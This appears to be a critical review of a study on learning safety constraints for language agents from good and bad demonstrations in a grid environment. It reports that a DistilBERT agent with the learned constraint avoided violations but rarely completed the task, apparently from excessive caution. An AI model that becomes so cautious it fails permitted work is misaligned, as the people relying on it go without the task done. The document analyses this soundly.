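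The proposal uses good and bad demonstrations. A bad one might be a reply that insults the user in a conversation, or drinking poison in a text game. The learner would estimate the reward and the constraints together, so that good demonstrations are likely under the reward and bad ones are unlikely once costs are subtracted. Like the unsafe trajectories in Li and colleagues' comparisons, bad demonstrations provide direct evidence of what is forbidden.

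Chua and colleagues tested only a small part of this. Their environment is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent reads "You are in room (x, y)" and replies with one of four directions. One room is dangerous at first, and a second becomes dangerous during training. The reward is given rather than inferred. The learned constraint is a table of 100 numbers, not a sentence, and each number estimates the probability of a violation for one room and direction.

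It also depends on the true constraint, because the experimenters classify a demonstration as bad if it enters a dangerous room. By their description, the training labels every step of a bad demonstration a "violation", including harmless early ones. A first step that occurs equally often in good and bad demonstrations would therefore get a violation probability near 50%. This may explain why some safe moves had raised values in the learned table.

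The table shows results from before the second room became dangerous, averaged over ten trials. DistilBERT is a small language model that Chua and colleagues fine-tuned on the same task.

| Agent | Safe arrivals | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Table, no constraint | 16% | 1.76 |
| Table, learned constraint | 21% | 0.83 |
| Table, hand-written constraint | 21% | 1.10 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 30% | 1.34 |
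| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20% | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT, hand-written constraint | 90% | 0.08 |

For the simple agent, the learned constraint did about as well as the hand-written one, but the violation counts varied so much between trials that the differences could be due to chance. The DistilBERT agent had no violations, which Chua and colleagues emphasise, but it reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. It would have these figures if it always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight. With the hand-written constraint, the same model arrived safely in 90% of episodes with very few violations, so it could do the task. The learned constraint had probably made it too cautious to cross the grid.

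The paper also claims better robustness to adversarial prompts than standard training from human feedback, but its experiments include neither adversarial prompts nor an agent trained from human feedback. To test the central idea, researchers would need a learner that writes a rule, such as "stay out of room (2, 2)", and a second agent that has to follow it without seeing the demonstrations.
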